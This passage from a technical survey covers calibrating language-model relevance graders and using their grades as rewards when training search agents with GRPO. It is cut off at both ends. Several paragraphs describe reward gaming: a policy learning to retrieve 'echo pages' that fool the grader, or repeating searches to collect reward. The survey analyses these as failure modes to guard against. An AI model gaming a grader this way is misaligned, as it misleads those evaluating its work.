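If score x is higher than score y, a monotone map f makes f(x) at least as high as f(y). Suppose the grader gives the echo page about cooked rice a 2 and the recipe a 1, although the correct scores under the rubric are 0 and 1. The map in the table changes the grader's scores to 1.53 and 0.65, so the echo page still ranks first. The map's output depends only on the score, so it lowers every 2 by the same amount, whether or not 2 was the correct score. Merging groups can create ties, but a monotone map cannot rank the recipe ahead of the echo page.

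Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026), in *Quantiles, Not Points*, confirmed this by comparing 17 correction methods on answers, summaries and conversations that people had scored from 1 to 5. The median rank correlation between model and human scores was 0.494 both before and after correction. Some of the methods can change the order of the scores, but on the whole they didn't improve it.

Correcting the order requires information besides the score. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) describes a version of isotonic regression that also uses an answer's length, so a long answer and a short one with the same raw score can get different corrected scores. A document grader could similarly use the share of the question's words that appear in the page. That might catch the echo page, but it could also penalise good pages that repeat the question.

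#### Quantile matching

Isotonic regression predicts the average human grade for each score, which tends to pull scores towards the middle. In the table, no document gets more than 2.25 after correction, although the assessor gave ten documents a 3. Quantile matching instead tries to reproduce the human mix of grades:

corrected score = the human grade at the same percentile as the grader's score

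The grader gave 84 of the 100 documents a 2 or less. When the assessor's grades are sorted from lowest to highest, the 84th is a 2, so the grader's 2s stay 2s. The grader gave 34 documents a 0 and 65 a 1 or less. The assessor's 34th grade is a 0, the 65th is a 1 and the 100th is a 3, so the grader's other scores don't change either, even though it overrated a third of the documents. If the grader had given only 50 documents a 0 or a 1, its 1s would have become 0s, because the assessor's 50th grade is a 0.

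Whole grades are too coarse for small corrections, and the top score always maps to the highest grade the assessor used. Mean scores work better because they have many more values, so some documents that used to get a 3 can move down to a 2.

Subasic and colleagues used a streaming version, which keeps running counts of both sets of grades and updates the map after each new human label. It reduced the median error by 31%, to 0.53 points on the five-point scale, and ranked first overall among the 17 methods. Stopping after 200 human labels gave about the same error as using all of them, and stopping after 100 was only about 2% worse.

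None of the methods worked well on a benchmark with a different rubric for each item. Document graders that use a separate rubric for each question could have the same problem, because a score of 2 may mean something different from one question to the next.

Matching the mix of human grades doesn't make the model's grades valid, since random grades can match it too. If the model's grades in the example were random, isotonic regression with enough labels would give every document a score of about 0.9, the average human grade, which would make the problem obvious.

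#### CORDIAL

When there are only a few dozen labels, a method with many parameters may fit their accidents. Wang, Wang and Halgamuge (2026), in *CORDIAL*, use five parameters, each of which corrects a typical fault in a model's probabilities:

- Temperature makes extreme probabilities less extreme.
- Offset moves every grade up or down the scale.
- Gain stretches the scale or squeezes it.
- Concentration sets how tightly the corrected probabilities cluster around the new grade.
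- Strength sets how much the grader counts compared with the overall mix of human grades.

After the temperature adjustment, the corrected probability of a human grade z is:

p(z) = strength × Σ q(y) G(z, gain × y + offset) + (1 − strength) × share of human grades equal to z

Here q(y) is the grader's probability for grade y, and the sum runs over all grades. G gives each grade z a probability proportional to exp(−concentration × (z − c)²), which forms a bell shape around the moved grade c.

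Suppose a grader puts all its probability on grade 2, and the parameters estimated from the labels are an offset of −0.5, a gain of 1, a concentration of 1 and a strength of 0.9. The centre moves from 2 to 1.5, and G gives grades 0 to 3 probabilities of 0.06, 0.44, 0.44 and 0.06. Mixing in 10% of the assessor's overall grade shares (0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1) changes these to 0.10, 0.42, 0.42 and 0.06, with a mean of 1.44.

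A simpler method without the offset could only mix the grader's probabilities with the overall shares, so it would give grade 1 a probability of at most 0.2, no matter how often the grader's 2s turned out to be 1s.

A few labels can't determine the five numbers exactly, so CORDIAL averages the predictions from many plausible settings and combines the result with three standard calibration methods. On product reviews and sentences from videos, its predicted probabilities were the best of nine methods in 76 of 80 tests with 5 to 100 labels. With 20 labels and the main model, it did as well as the strongest alternative did with 28 to 54. Dirichlet calibration, a more flexible method that would need 20 parameters for four grades, outperformed it only with 500 to 2,000 labels.

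Wang and colleagues prove that the five-parameter correction never turns a higher reading into a lower prediction, so, like a monotone map, it can't correct a wrong order. More flexible methods can change the order, but with few labels they may make it worse. Fitted on 20 labels, Dirichlet calibration reversed some neighbouring grades in 45% to 70% of cases. The study used four small models and did not test CORDIAL on retrieved documents, so its advantage for document grading is a reasonable guess at best.

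### Comparing scores across questions

Using a single calibration map for all questions assumes that the grader makes the same kind of error on each. Preferences between documents are harder to calibrate because their scores have no common scale.

Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, solve this with item response theory, a method that exam boards use to compare candidates who share some questions. Here the candidates are documents, and the exam is a set of five yes/no criteria that is the same for every search question. The method has three steps:

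1. A language model compares the documents for one question in groups of ten, and the results give each document a preference score.
2. The model checks each document against the five criteria.
3. A statistical model finds a multiplier and an offset for each question that turn its preference scores into "abilities", which predict how likely the documents are to pass the criteria.

The chance that a document passes a criterion is:

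chance of passing = σ(discrimination × (ability − difficulty))

Difficulty is the ability at which a document has an even chance of passing, and discrimination is how sharply the chance rises with ability. With Schmidt and colleagues' fitted values, documents with abilities of −2 and 0 have these chances:

| Criterion | Discrimination | Difficulty | Ability −2 | Ability 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the topic | 1.17 | −2.57 | 66% | 95% |
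| Has useful information | 1.05 | −2.00 | 50% | 89% |
| Discusses the particular detail asked about | 0.94 | −0.25 | 16% | 56% |
| Answers directly | 1.16 | 0.71 | 4% | 31% |
| Treats the topic in depth | 0.69 | 4.12 | 1% | 6% |

If the best page for one question passes only the first criterion, the offset for that question will be low, and the page will rank below a mediocre page for a question with better results.

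To test the method, 46 annotators graded documents without seeing the model's scores. Calibration raised the correlation between a question's average score and its average human grade from 0.538 to 0.795. It doesn't change the order that the comparisons gave the documents within each question, because the multiplier is positive.

The fit uses only the model's own verdicts on the criteria, with no human labels. This makes the method easy to apply to new questions, but it can't remove a bias that affects those verdicts. If the model wrongly decides that echo pages answer the question directly, those pages will also score too high on the common scale.

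### Correcting an average

Someone who only wants to know what share of a system's results are relevant doesn't need to correct every score. Prediction-powered inference corrects the average directly:

corrected average = model's average on all documents + (human average − model's average) on the labelled sample

Suppose a model labels 60% of 10,000 documents relevant. In a random sample of 200 of them, the model labels 58% relevant and people label 46% relevant. The model's figure is 12 percentage points too high on the sample, so the corrected estimate for all 10,000 is 60 − 12, or 48%.

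The method also gives a margin of error. Oosterhuis, Jagerman and colleagues (2024), in *Reliable Confidence Intervals for Information Retrieval Evaluation Using Generative A.I*, use this formula for a 95% interval:

margin = 1.96 × √(variance of the errors / labelled sample size + variance of the model's scores / total number)

The margin depends on how much the errors vary. If the model wrongly accepts 34 of the 200 documents and wrongly rejects 10, the margin is about 6.4 points, only slightly narrower than the 6.9 points from using the 200 human labels alone. If it wrongly accepts 24 and rejects none, the bias is still 12 points, but the margin falls to 4.6. A model whose errors all go in one direction is easier to correct than one that errs in both. These figures assume the documents are independent. Documents for the same question usually aren't, so Oosterhuis and colleagues average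 over whole questions.

In the paper's tests, the method needed fewer than 20 labelled questions on Deep Learning data, and fewer than 40 on a collection of news articles, for its intervals to contain the true value 95% of the time. The usual method with human labels alone needed about 40 on the first and was still slightly below 95% with 100 on the second. The new intervals weren't narrower than the usual ones, but those from a second method, conformal risk control, were. It raises and lowers the model's grade probabilities until the resulting range covers the human result often enough on the labelled questions, and it can produce a separate interval for each question.

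#### A test in a shop

Divekar and Majumder used prediction-powered inference to choose between two ways of rewriting shopping queries for an Amazon service in India. They had human labels for 100 queries and model labels for 8,400 more. The table gives the estimated share of relevant products in the top four under the strict definition of relevance. A random adjustment hides the true levels, so only the differences are meaningful.

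| Estimate | No rewriting | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model's yes/no labels | 82.0% | 84.0% | 84.3% |
| Human labels | 61.1% | 65.7% | 63.6% |
| Corrected | 55.3% | 60.3% | 59.4% |

The model rated version 2 slightly higher, but the corrected estimate put version 1 ahead. In a live test, version 1 raised daily sales by 4.1% and version 2 by 1.7%. Divekar and Majumder conclude that their method predicted the winner.

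The evidence for that is thin. The corrected estimates for the top one and top two products favoured version 2 by less than one percentage point, but the human labels alone favoured version 1 by about two points or slightly less each time. All the estimates agree that both versions beat the original search, which is the stronger result.

#### When the sample no longer matches

The correction assumes that the labelled sample resembles the rest of the documents. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that estimates of this kind can go wrong when it doesn't. They recommend an older formula, which uses the model's sensitivity (the share of relevant documents it accepts) and specificity (the share of irrelevant documents it rejects):

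corrected share = (share the model accepts + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

In the example with 34 wrong acceptances and 10 wrong rejections, sensitivity is 82/92, or 0.89, and specificity is 74/108, or 0.69. The corrected share is 49%, close to the 48% above. Suppose 80% of the documents from a better search system are relevant, and the model's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. The model will accept 78% of them. Subtracting the same 12 points gives 66%, far too low, while the older formula gives the correct 80%.

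Optimising a policy against the grader can make both corrections inaccurate. Suppose the policy learns to retrieve pages like the echo page, which the grader wrongly accepts. The grader accepts 80% of the documents, but people would accept only 50%. Subtracting 12 points gives 68%, and the older formula gives 84%. Both estimates are too high because the grader's specificity has fallen and the old labels, which may cover few such pages, don't reflect the drop.

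Landesberg and Narayan test the correction again for each new policy by labeling a small sample of its output and checking whether the corrected scores are right on average. If they aren't, the team has to refit the correction or stop reporting absolute scores for that policy. In their experiment, which used GPT-5 in place of human assessors, a correction fitted on one chatbot's answers worked for three similar chatbots. The test detected that it didn't work for a fourth, deliberately unhelpful chatbot, whose corrected scores were 0.31 too high on average.

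## Turning grades into a reward for a search agent

A calibrated grader can describe a finished search system. Training one requires a reward for every attempt, thousands of times over, while the policy keeps changing. For a search agent, the training loop usually runs like this:

1. The policy reads a question and writes a search query.
2. A search engine returns a few documents, typically three to ten.
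3. The policy reads them, then either writes another query or answers.
4. A program compares the answer with a known correct one. A grader may also score the documents from each search.
5. The training software combines the scores into a reward, and does the same for several more attempts at the question.
6. GRPO makes the above-average attempts more likely. It trains the policy only on the text that the policy wrote, not on the documents.

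The simplest way to combine the scores is:

reward = answer score + weight × average document grade

With a weight of zero, this is answer-only training. Dropping the answer score instead would make the grader's opinion the whole reward.

### What answer-only rewards miss

*SmartSearch* (Wen, Dong and Dou, 2026) gives an example of a good search in a failed attempt. The agent has to find which actor born on February 15, 1914 stars in the film *An Annapolis Story*. Its first search finds the cast, which includes Kevin McCarthy. Its second query, "birthdate of Kevin McCarthy", brings up a politician born in 1965, so the agent rejects the right man. Adding the word "actor" to the query fixes the problem. A reward based only on the final answer gives the whole attempt a 0, so if other attempts at the same question succeed, GRPO discourages the good first query as much as the bad second one.

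GRPO gets no training signal from a question if all the attempts fail or all succeed. This is common. *ARBOR* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) trained three models, and between 41% and 48% of the groups of attempts had identical answer rewards.

Rewarding only the final answer also leaves bad search habits in place. In *Beyond Outcome Reward*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained a 3-billion-parameter model this way and examined its searches on seven sets of questions. In 23% of attempts, it skipped searching, repeated a query or sent an invalid one. It answered correctly in 20% of those attempts and 52% of the rest. The gap probably overstates the harm from bad searches, because a hard question can cause both repeated searches and a wrong answer.

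### One grade in a group of eight

Adding document grades to the reward can break ties, but GRPO can turn a small grading error into a large training signal. Suppose the policy makes eight attempts, each with one search that returns one document, and the document's grade is the whole reward.

| Rewards | Advantage of the highest | Advantage of the others |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 1s | 0 | 0 |
| Seven 1s and a 2 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
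| Seven 1s and a 3 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Seven 1s and a 1.25 | 2.65 | −0.38 |

In the second row, the mean is 1.125 and the standard deviation is 0.33, so the top attempt gets 0.875 / 0.33, or 2.65. It gets the same number whether its document was better or the grader made a mistake, and the size of the difference doesn't matter either. *Search-G1* (Cheng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proves more generally that dividing by the group's standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards and keeps only their pattern.

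This makes averaging less helpful than it looks. Suppose all eight documents deserve a 1, and each grade has an independent 5% chance of being a 2. With one grade per document, 34% of groups contain at least one mistaken grade. With four grades per document, a document with one mistaken grade averages 1.25, and it still gets an advantage of 2.65 if the other documents all average 1. Because there are now 32 chances for a mistake, the share of groups with at least one rises to 81%.

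There are two simple fixes:

- Take the majority of three grades instead of their average. This reduces the share of groups with a false difference to about 6%, at three times the original number of calls.
- Skip the division by the standard deviation, or set a minimum for it. Without the division, the attempt with one mistaken grade gets an advantage of 0.22 after averaging four grades, compared with 0.875 for a single grade.

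Averaging repeated grades helps when the documents differ in quality. If two documents are half a grade apart and the random error has a standard deviation of 0.45, a single grade for each puts them in the wrong order about 22% of the time. Averaging four grades for each reduces this to 6%. Neither averaging nor voting helps if the grader gives an echo page a 2 every time.

Using the mean of the grader's probabilities, as described under calibration, requires no extra calls. It also breaks most ties, so it has the same problem. If seven attempts each have a mean score of 1.02 and an eighth has 1.05, the eighth gets an advantage of 2.65. The small differences carry some information, but in Wang, Zhang and Choi's test they put nearly a third of tied pairs in the wrong order.

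Grading each document several times is expensive during training. With eight attempts per question, three searches per attempt and three documents per search, one question takes 72 grading calls even if each document is graded only once. A batch of 128 questions takes 9,216 calls, and 200 batches cost about $18,000 at a cent per call. Grading each document four times would raise that to about $74,000. Grading all three documents from a search in one call would cut either figure by about two-thirds, if the price per call stayed the same.

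### Contribution-weighted GRPO

One way to limit the damage from a bad grade is to let the grader decide only which searches get credit for a correct answer. Wang, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-based Search Agents via Contribution Weighted Group Relative Policy Optimization*, first calculate the usual advantage from the final answers. If an attempt is correct, a judge, the open model GPT-OSS-120B, gives each of its searches two marks:

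- Retrieval is 1 if the documents are relevant to the question and add useful information that earlier searches had not found. Otherwise it is 0.
- Reasoning is 1 if the documents retrieved so far support the agent's reasoning and the new query seeks something it still needs. Otherwise it is 0.

Multiplying the marks gives p, which is 1 only if both are 1. The advantage for each search is then:

advantage = answer advantage × number of searches × exp(αp) / (sum of exp(αp) over all searches)

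The setting α controls how strongly the marks count. At 0, every search gets the same credit, as in plain GRPO. The main experiments set it to infinity, which divides all the credit equally among the searches with p = 1. Here is an example with an answer advantage of 1:

| Search | Retrieval | Reasoning | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Second, repeats the first | 0 | 1 | 0 |
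| Third, based on a misreading | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fourth | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The average is still 1, so the judge can't make the attempt as a whole look better. In a failed attempt, every search gets the same negative advantage, because it is hard to tell which one caused the failure. The method can't help with tied groups, which have no advantage to redistribute.

On 400 hard questions, the method raised the share of exactly correct answers from 29.88% to 31.38% for an 8-billion-parameter model and from 21.00% to 22.31% for a 1.7-billion-parameter model. With the larger model, dropping the retrieval mark lowered the result to 29.19%, and dropping the reasoning mark lowered it to 28.56%. Retrieval marks alone were therefore worse than no marks. Wang and colleagues explain that such marks can reward a search even when the agent misinterprets the documents. The differences are small, though, since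 1.5 percentage points is equivalent to six questions out of 400.

The judge agreed with a human annotator on 93 of 97 searches. All 97 came from successful attempts, the only attempts the judge scores in training. Training took 11.7 hours on five GPUs instead of 8.8 hours on four, or about 66% more GPU time.

### Scoring each query in SmartSearch

*SmartSearch* lets query scores change the reward itself. A fixed rule marks a query as redundant if too many of its documents have already appeared in earlier searches. A small model then checks whether the query was necessary and whether the results contain what it was looking for. This model sees the known answer to the question. A query counts as good only if it passes both checks, and the reward, apart from a term for correct formatting, is:

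- for a correct answer: 1 − γ × number of bad queries, but no lower than a floor
- for a wrong answer: γ × number of good queries, but no higher than a ceiling

With γ = 0.1, a correct answer after two bad queries earns 0.8 and a wrong answer after three good ones earns 0.3. Setting the minimum reward for correct answers above the maximum for wrong ones ensures that correct answers always earn more.

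The method also rewrites bad queries during training and lets the agent continue from the new version. The group then contains attempts that are identical up to that query, so a difference in their rewards says more about the query itself. Wen and colleagues tested the two parts separately in the final stage of training, on a model with 3 billion parameters:

| Final stage | Exactly correct answers, average of four test sets |
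|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 34.8% |
| With rewriting only | 35.1% |
| With query scores only | 35.8% |
| With both | 37.5% |

The best competing method reached 30.1%, but even plain GRPO beats that because the model had been through two earlier training stages. Those stages also used the query scores, the first to choose examples to imitate and the second to pick the better of two attempts. In the first stage, keeping only examples in which every query was good raised the result from 28.7% to 31.7% while using only 60% of the data.

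The small scoring model agreed with people on just over 80% of queries, compared with nearly 90% for the larger model that had labelled the small model's training data. Using the larger model for both scoring and rewriting improved the agent's answers by less than one point and took almost five times as long.

#### What the novelty condition prevents

Without a novelty condition, an agent could find one good page and collect a reward for finding it again. Under the *SmartSearch* formula with γ = 0.1, a failed attempt that ran the same good search five times could earn 0.5 without the condition, but earns 0.1 with it. Contribution-weighted GRPO distributes a fixed amount of credit, so repetition couldn't raise the total, but without the condition it would reinforce the repeated searches as much as the original.

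The two methods define novelty differently. *SmartSearch* checks for identical documents, so a second page with the same facts counts as new. The judge in contribution-weighted GRPO checks for new information, so it wouldn't count that page as new, but it also gives no credit for confirming a doubtful fact with a second source. Neither definition stops an agent from splitting one useful search into several smaller ones that each find something new.

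### Comparing whole attempts in ARBOR

*ARBOR* is aimed at tied groups. It compares whole attempts, using rules about good searching that it develops during training:

1. A language model compares the attempt with the best answer to the worst attempt and to the runner-up. It writes draft rules about the search behaviour that separates them.
2. The software keeps a draft only if its scores vary within the group and rise with the quality of the answers.
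3. The model merges the surviving drafts into general rules that apply to any question. The software later drops rules that stop telling attempts apart or no longer match answer quality.
4. For each new group, a judge compares pairs of attempts under two of the rules. A win is worth 1, a tie 0.5 and a loss 0.
5. The software averages each attempt's results, subtracts the group's average, multiplies by 0.1 and adds this to the answer score.

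Its most frequently used rule rewards queries that name the exact entity and attribute needed. For example, "Birthdate of actor Kevin McCarthy" would score well.

For the model with 8 billion parameters, the share of groups with identical rewards fell from 40.7% to 23.4%. Groups that had identical rewards because every answer was wrong fell from 14.3% of all groups to 5.6%. These figures measure whether rewards differ within a group, not whether the better attempt gets the higher reward. The weight of 0.1 doesn't protect against rewarding a worse attempt when every answer is wrong, because GRPO's division cancels it. *ARBOR* does discard a rule's scores when they barely vary within a group, which should remove some of the noise.

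The results for answers are better evidence. Across the three models, exact matches were 1.5 to 2.0 percentage points higher than with plain GRPO, and accuracy as judged by a language model was 2.0 to 4.2 points higher. That judge was also used in training, but Liu and colleagues report the same trend with a different judge.

Reusing rules across questions seems to improve accuracy, since a version that discarded each rule after one group was 1.0 to 2.7 points less accurate. Another version used a fixed rubric for each question, written from its known answer. It beat plain GRPO by 1.3 points with the smallest model but trailed it by 4.1 points with the largest.

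### Rewards that need no judge of documents

#### Finding a known answer

If the correct answer is known, a program can check whether it appears in the retrieved text. DeSA, the method from *Beyond Outcome Reward*, trains a search agent in two stages. In the first, an attempt gets a reward of 1 if any retrieved document contains the answer and 0 otherwise. In the second, the reward depends only on the final answer.

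For the 3-billion-parameter model, this cut the share of attempts with bad search habits from 23% to 7% and raised the share that found the answer from 59.5% to 64.5%. Answer accuracy was 8.0% higher than with answer-only training, and 5.6% higher for a 7-billion-parameter model. Wang and colleagues also tried a penalty for repeated queries and a reward for the share of documents containing the answer. The simple check generally worked better than either. It already rewards novelty to some extent, since finding the answer twice earns nothing extra.

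String matching can credit an unrelated passage that happens to contain the answer. In *Beyond Outcome Rewards*, Huang, Hou and colleagues (2026) compared it with a stricter measure, coverage. They built 14,000 questions, each with a known list of the facts needed to answer it and the passages that contain those facts. An attempt's coverage is the share of these facts for which it has found all the required passages. The researchers also compared crediting the whole attempt with crediting only the search that found something new.

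| Training of a model with 4 billion parameters | Answer F1, seven test sets |
|---|---|
| Answer only | 51.25 |
| Coverage, credit to the whole attempt | 52.64 |
| Coverage, credit to the search | 54.34 |
| Answer match, credit to the search | 53.51 |

String matching helped only when the right search got the credit. When Huang and colleagues shuffled the credit between attempts, answer F1 (a measure of how many words the answer shares with the correct one) fell to 50.39, below the score for answer-only training.

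*ARBOR* also tests how much of the benefit comes from breaking ties. Giving coverage credit only in tied groups lowered F1 by 2.27 points, while giving it only in the other groups lowered F1 by 0.32. Both restrictions also reduced the total credit, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of breaking ties, but it suggests that breaking ties accounts for less of the benefit than the design assumes.

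The extra points came from finding more evidence. Average coverage on a separate set of questions rose from 27.5% to 32.0%, but answers with the same coverage were no better than before. Rewarding retrieval apparently didn't make the model better at using what it found.

#### Gains in answerability

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OASES*, reward a search for making the question easier to answer. After each search, the model tries to answer from what it has found so far, and a program scores that answer:

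search reward = 0.5 × (score after the search − score before it)

In the McCarthy example, the model might guess wrongly after finding the cast and answer correctly after finding the right birth date. The first search would earn 0 and the second 0.5. The formula needs no separate novelty rule, because the same evidence can't raise the score twice. But the first search gets no credit, even though the second depended on it.

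The choice of model for these trial answers matters a lot. *OASES* uses the policy itself and trains it on the trial answers as well as the searches. The table gives answer F1 for a policy with 7 billion parameters:

| Version | HotpotQA | 2WikiMultihopQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 60.62 | 59.69 | 30.73 |
| GPT-4o writes the trial answers | 57.38 | 58.82 | 28.24 |
| No search reward or training on trial answers | 58.42 | 58.00 | 28.79 |

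With GPT-4o, the search reward did more harm than good on two of the three test sets. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to an evaluator that doesn't adapt to the policy. GPT-4o may also answer some questions correctly without searching, in which case a useful search would produce no gain.

#### Signals from inside the policy

*Search-G1* estimates two things from the policy's internal activations: the chance that it could answer without searching (b), and the chance that its answer would change if the retrieved documents were removed (d). A correct answer earns:

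- after searching: 1 + bonus × d × (1 − b), minus a penalty for more than one search
- without searching: 1 + bonus × b

The reward therefore favours searching when the model needs to and relying on the results when it searches. It applies to the whole attempt, so it doesn't identify which searches were useful.

The estimates need regular updates, so the software refits them every 25 training steps after testing the current policy with search disabled and with documents removed. Without refitting, by step 150 the estimate of reliance on documents could tell a reliant answer from a non-reliant one only 59% of the time, little better than the 50% expected from guessing. After refitting, it could do so 88% of the time.

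Cheng and colleagues also trained policies with GPT-5 as a judge of how well the evidence supported each finished attempt. *Search-G1* gave more exactly correct answers on all four test sets, including 45.3% against 40.2% on one set of Google queries with the smaller policy. It also used 2.1 searches per question on that set instead of 3.2. When people checked whether the documents supported the correct answers, the two methods were practically equal, with correct and supported answers to 36.0% of all questions for *Search-G1* and 35.5% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 rewards were also more expensive.

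### The case for and against grading documents

The gains over answer-only training within each study are:

| Method | Needs a language model as judge | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution-weighted GRPO (8B) | Yes | 1.5 points, exact match |
| SmartSearch, final stage (3B) | Yes | 2.7 points, exact match |
| ARBOR (8B) | Yes | 2.0 points, exact match |
| DeSA (3B) | No | 8.0% in accuracy |
| Coverage, credit to the search (4B) | No | 3.1 points, F1 |
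| OASES (7B) | No | 1.7 to 2.2 points, F1 |
| Search-G1 (3B) | No | 5.6 to 10.1 points, exact match |

The models, questions and baselines differ too much to rank the methods. The baseline for *Search-G1* also included a bonus for answering without a search. But the table gives no evidence that a judge is worth its cost when the answers are already known. Huang and colleagues cite an earlier study by Jin and colleagues that found only limited gains from rewarding retrieval, so the benefit isn't guaranteed even if a judge makes no errors.

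The best argument for grading documents is that many questions have no short answer to match. String matching can't check a response to a request for the main arguments about a new law, but a grader with a rubric can still assess whether a page helps. It can also give partial credit to a search that finds the cast list but not the birth date, progress that DeSA and OASES may miss.

The judge-based methods above don't show that training on document grades alone works, because they all depend on known answers and keep the final answer in the reward. Contribution-weighted GRPO uses the known answers to decide which attempts to score, *SmartSearch* shows them to its scoring model, and *ARBOR* uses them to choose its rules. The poor result for retrieval marks in contribution-weighted GRPO is a reason for caution even when the final answer still counts toward the reward.

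For questions with known answers, I expect the best starting point to be string matching, with credit going to the search that found the answer. String matching takes almost no compute, and its errors are easy to inspect.

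## Using the grader's written feedback

A numerical reward discards the grader's comment. Suppose a search agent sends the query "how long does rice keep" and gets a page about raw rice. A grade of 1 shows that the search went badly, but not why. If the comment is "covers raw rice, not cooked", the agent can use that to add "cooked" to the query.

There are three ways to use a comment like this:

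- **Search again.** The agent reads the comment and writes a better query.
- **Train on the second attempt.** The policy learns to write straight away the query that it wrote after reading the comment.
- **Train on the comment.** The policy learns to predict what the grader will write about an attempt.

The first needs a grader whenever the agent is in use. The other two need it only during training.

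### Searching again

Alam, Salemi and Zamani (2026), in *Critic-R*, tested the first use on real search queries. After each search, the agent reads the documents and writes down its thoughts. A second model, the critic, uses these to decide whether the agent found what it needed, and gives a reason. If the answer is no, the critic rewrites the query with the help of that reason, for at most two rounds. These are the shares of exactly correct answers, averaged over four sets of questions that take several searches:

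| Agent | No critic | 14B critic | 32B critic | 72B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B | 20.7% | 21.7% | 22.2% | 23.2% |
| 7B | 29.7% | 31.1% | 32.9% | 31.9% |
| 14B | 34.7% | 38.1% | 38.9% | 39.0% |

Every critic helped, although the largest wasn't always the best. But each search in this test returned only one document. Giving the 14B agent three documents per search, with no critic, raised its score to 40.0%, higher than any critic raised it. The comparison also doesn't separate the benefit of the critic's written reason from the benefit of trying again.

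The critic had an advantage over an ordinary document grader because it could read the agent's thoughts. Alam and colleagues tested how much this matters by training the search engine on the critic's verdicts. With three documents per search, this training raised the agent's score from 40.0% to 41.3%. When the critic was given only the question, the query and the documents, as a document grader would be, training on its verdicts lowered the score to 39.0%.

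### Training on comments

Song, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback*, developed a method for each of the two training uses. The first, self-distillation, works like this:

1. The policy makes several attempts at a question, and a larger model comments on each.
2. The policy reads each comment and tries again.
3. Training makes a good second attempt more likely as a response to the question alone, without the comment.

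The advantage of a second attempt is:

advantage = reward of the second attempt − average reward of the first attempts

If four first attempts earn 0, 0, 0 and 1, and all four second attempts earn 1, each second attempt gets an advantage of 0.75, which is its reward minus the first attempts' mean of 0.25. GRPO would normally compare the second attempts only with each other, giving each an advantage of 0, so the policy would learn nothing from the comments.

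The second method, feedback modelling, adds a term to the usual reinforcement learning objective that trains the policy to predict the grader's comment. In the rice example, the policy would learn that a query without "cooked" tends to get the comment "covers raw rice". It can then comment on its own attempts when no grader is available.

Song and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on logic puzzles about people who always lie or always tell the truth. The model solved 37% of the puzzles on its first attempt after plain GRPO training, 80% after self-distillation and 88% after feedback modelling. Letting the model read comments and retry during ordinary GRPO training didn't improve its first attempts, 35% of which succeeded. In a separate test of self-distillation, replacing the comments with just "correct" or "incorrect" gave worse results.

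Luo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards*, reverse feedback modelling by training the policy to predict the attempt from the comment. During training, they put the comment before the question. When the policy is used, they put a favourable comment such as "correct and clear" there instead, and the policy writes an answer that would deserve it. The policy solved 68.5% of one set of mathematics problems after a favourable comment and 17.1% after an unfavourable one.

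*Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes Critique-GRPO, which generates second attempts only when every first attempt has failed, because plain GRPO gets no signal in that case. It adds some of the second attempts to the group and gives extra weight to correct ones that the policy was unlikely to write unaided.

*Bootstrapping Exploration with Group-Level Natural Language Feedback in Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) presents GOLF, a method that puts all the failed attempts at a question into one prompt, together with the comments on them. The policy can then combine the good parts of several failed attempts. If the group's average reward is low, GOLF replaces one of the failed attempts with a successful new one.

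The table compares each method with the best result in the same study from training on numerical rewards alone:

| Method | Task | Numbers only | With comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation | Logic puzzles | 37.3% | 80.2% |
| Feedback modelling | Logic puzzles | 37.3% | 88.0% |
| Self-distillation | Mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 54.8% |
| Feedback modelling | Mathematics (MATH500) | 52.6% | 56.7% |
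| Predicting the attempt from the comment | Mathematics, five test sets | 38.4% | 38.7% |
| Critique-GRPO (Qwen2.5 7B) | Mathematics, science and general reasoning | 42.7% | 47.1% |
| GOLF (Llama 3.1 8B) | Chat and writing, average score | 40.1 | 50.2 |
| GOLF (Qwen3 8B) | Chat and writing, average score | 67.1 | 69.3 |

The gains are large on puzzles but only a few points on mathematics. Nearly two-thirds of Critique-GRPO's 4.4-point gain comes from one small test of 40 competition problems, on which the score rose from 40% to 62.5%, a difference of nine problems.

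It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from the content of the comments. Critique-GRPO scored 44.6% when the comment was only "the generated solution is incorrect", so the full explanations account for about 2.5 points of the 4.4-point gain. When Zhang and colleagues added the parts of the method one at a time, second attempts based on comments contributed 0.6 points, and the extra weight for unlikely correct attempts contributed 3.1. In GOLF, removing the comments lowered the average score by 18.9% on chat and writing but only 4.9% on mathematics.

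#### Search agents

None of these four studies trained a search agent. The closest test is *Why Does Feedback-Augmented Self-Distillation Fail to Improve Retrieval-Interleaved Search Agents?* (Yang, Meng and Wen, 2026), which used a successful attempt at the same question as feedback instead of a comment. The teacher was a copy of the policy that could see this attempt, and the policy learned to imitate the teacher without seeing the attempt itself.

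The basic version failed. The teacher often did better than the policy, but the policy didn't learn from it, and its success rate stayed near zero for much of the training. The policy fell back on stock patterns of reasoning and searching that had little to do with the question. Updating the teacher more slowly than the policy raised the average share of exactly correct answers from 11.4% before training to 20.6%, but plain GRPO reached 34.8% from the same starting model.

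Yang and colleagues suggest that the teacher behaves as if it had already found the evidence, while the policy still has to search for it. Comments could cause a similar problem. "Covers raw rice, not cooked" teaches a habit that works without the comment, because the word "cooked" is in the question. "The answer is three to four days" might teach the policy to put "three to four days" in its first query. For a new question, it would have to guess the answer to do this. If this is right, comments for training should describe what is wrong with the query or the page and leave out the answer.

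### Does the comment explain the grade?

Asking for reasons before the grade sometimes improves agreement with people. Alaofi and colleagues compared a prompt that asked for only a number with one that asked for an explanation first. The table shows the results for the larger models on retrieved passages, after merging the grades into yes/no labels:

| Model | Accuracy, number only | Accuracy, explanation first | Marked relevant, number only | Marked relevant, explanation first |
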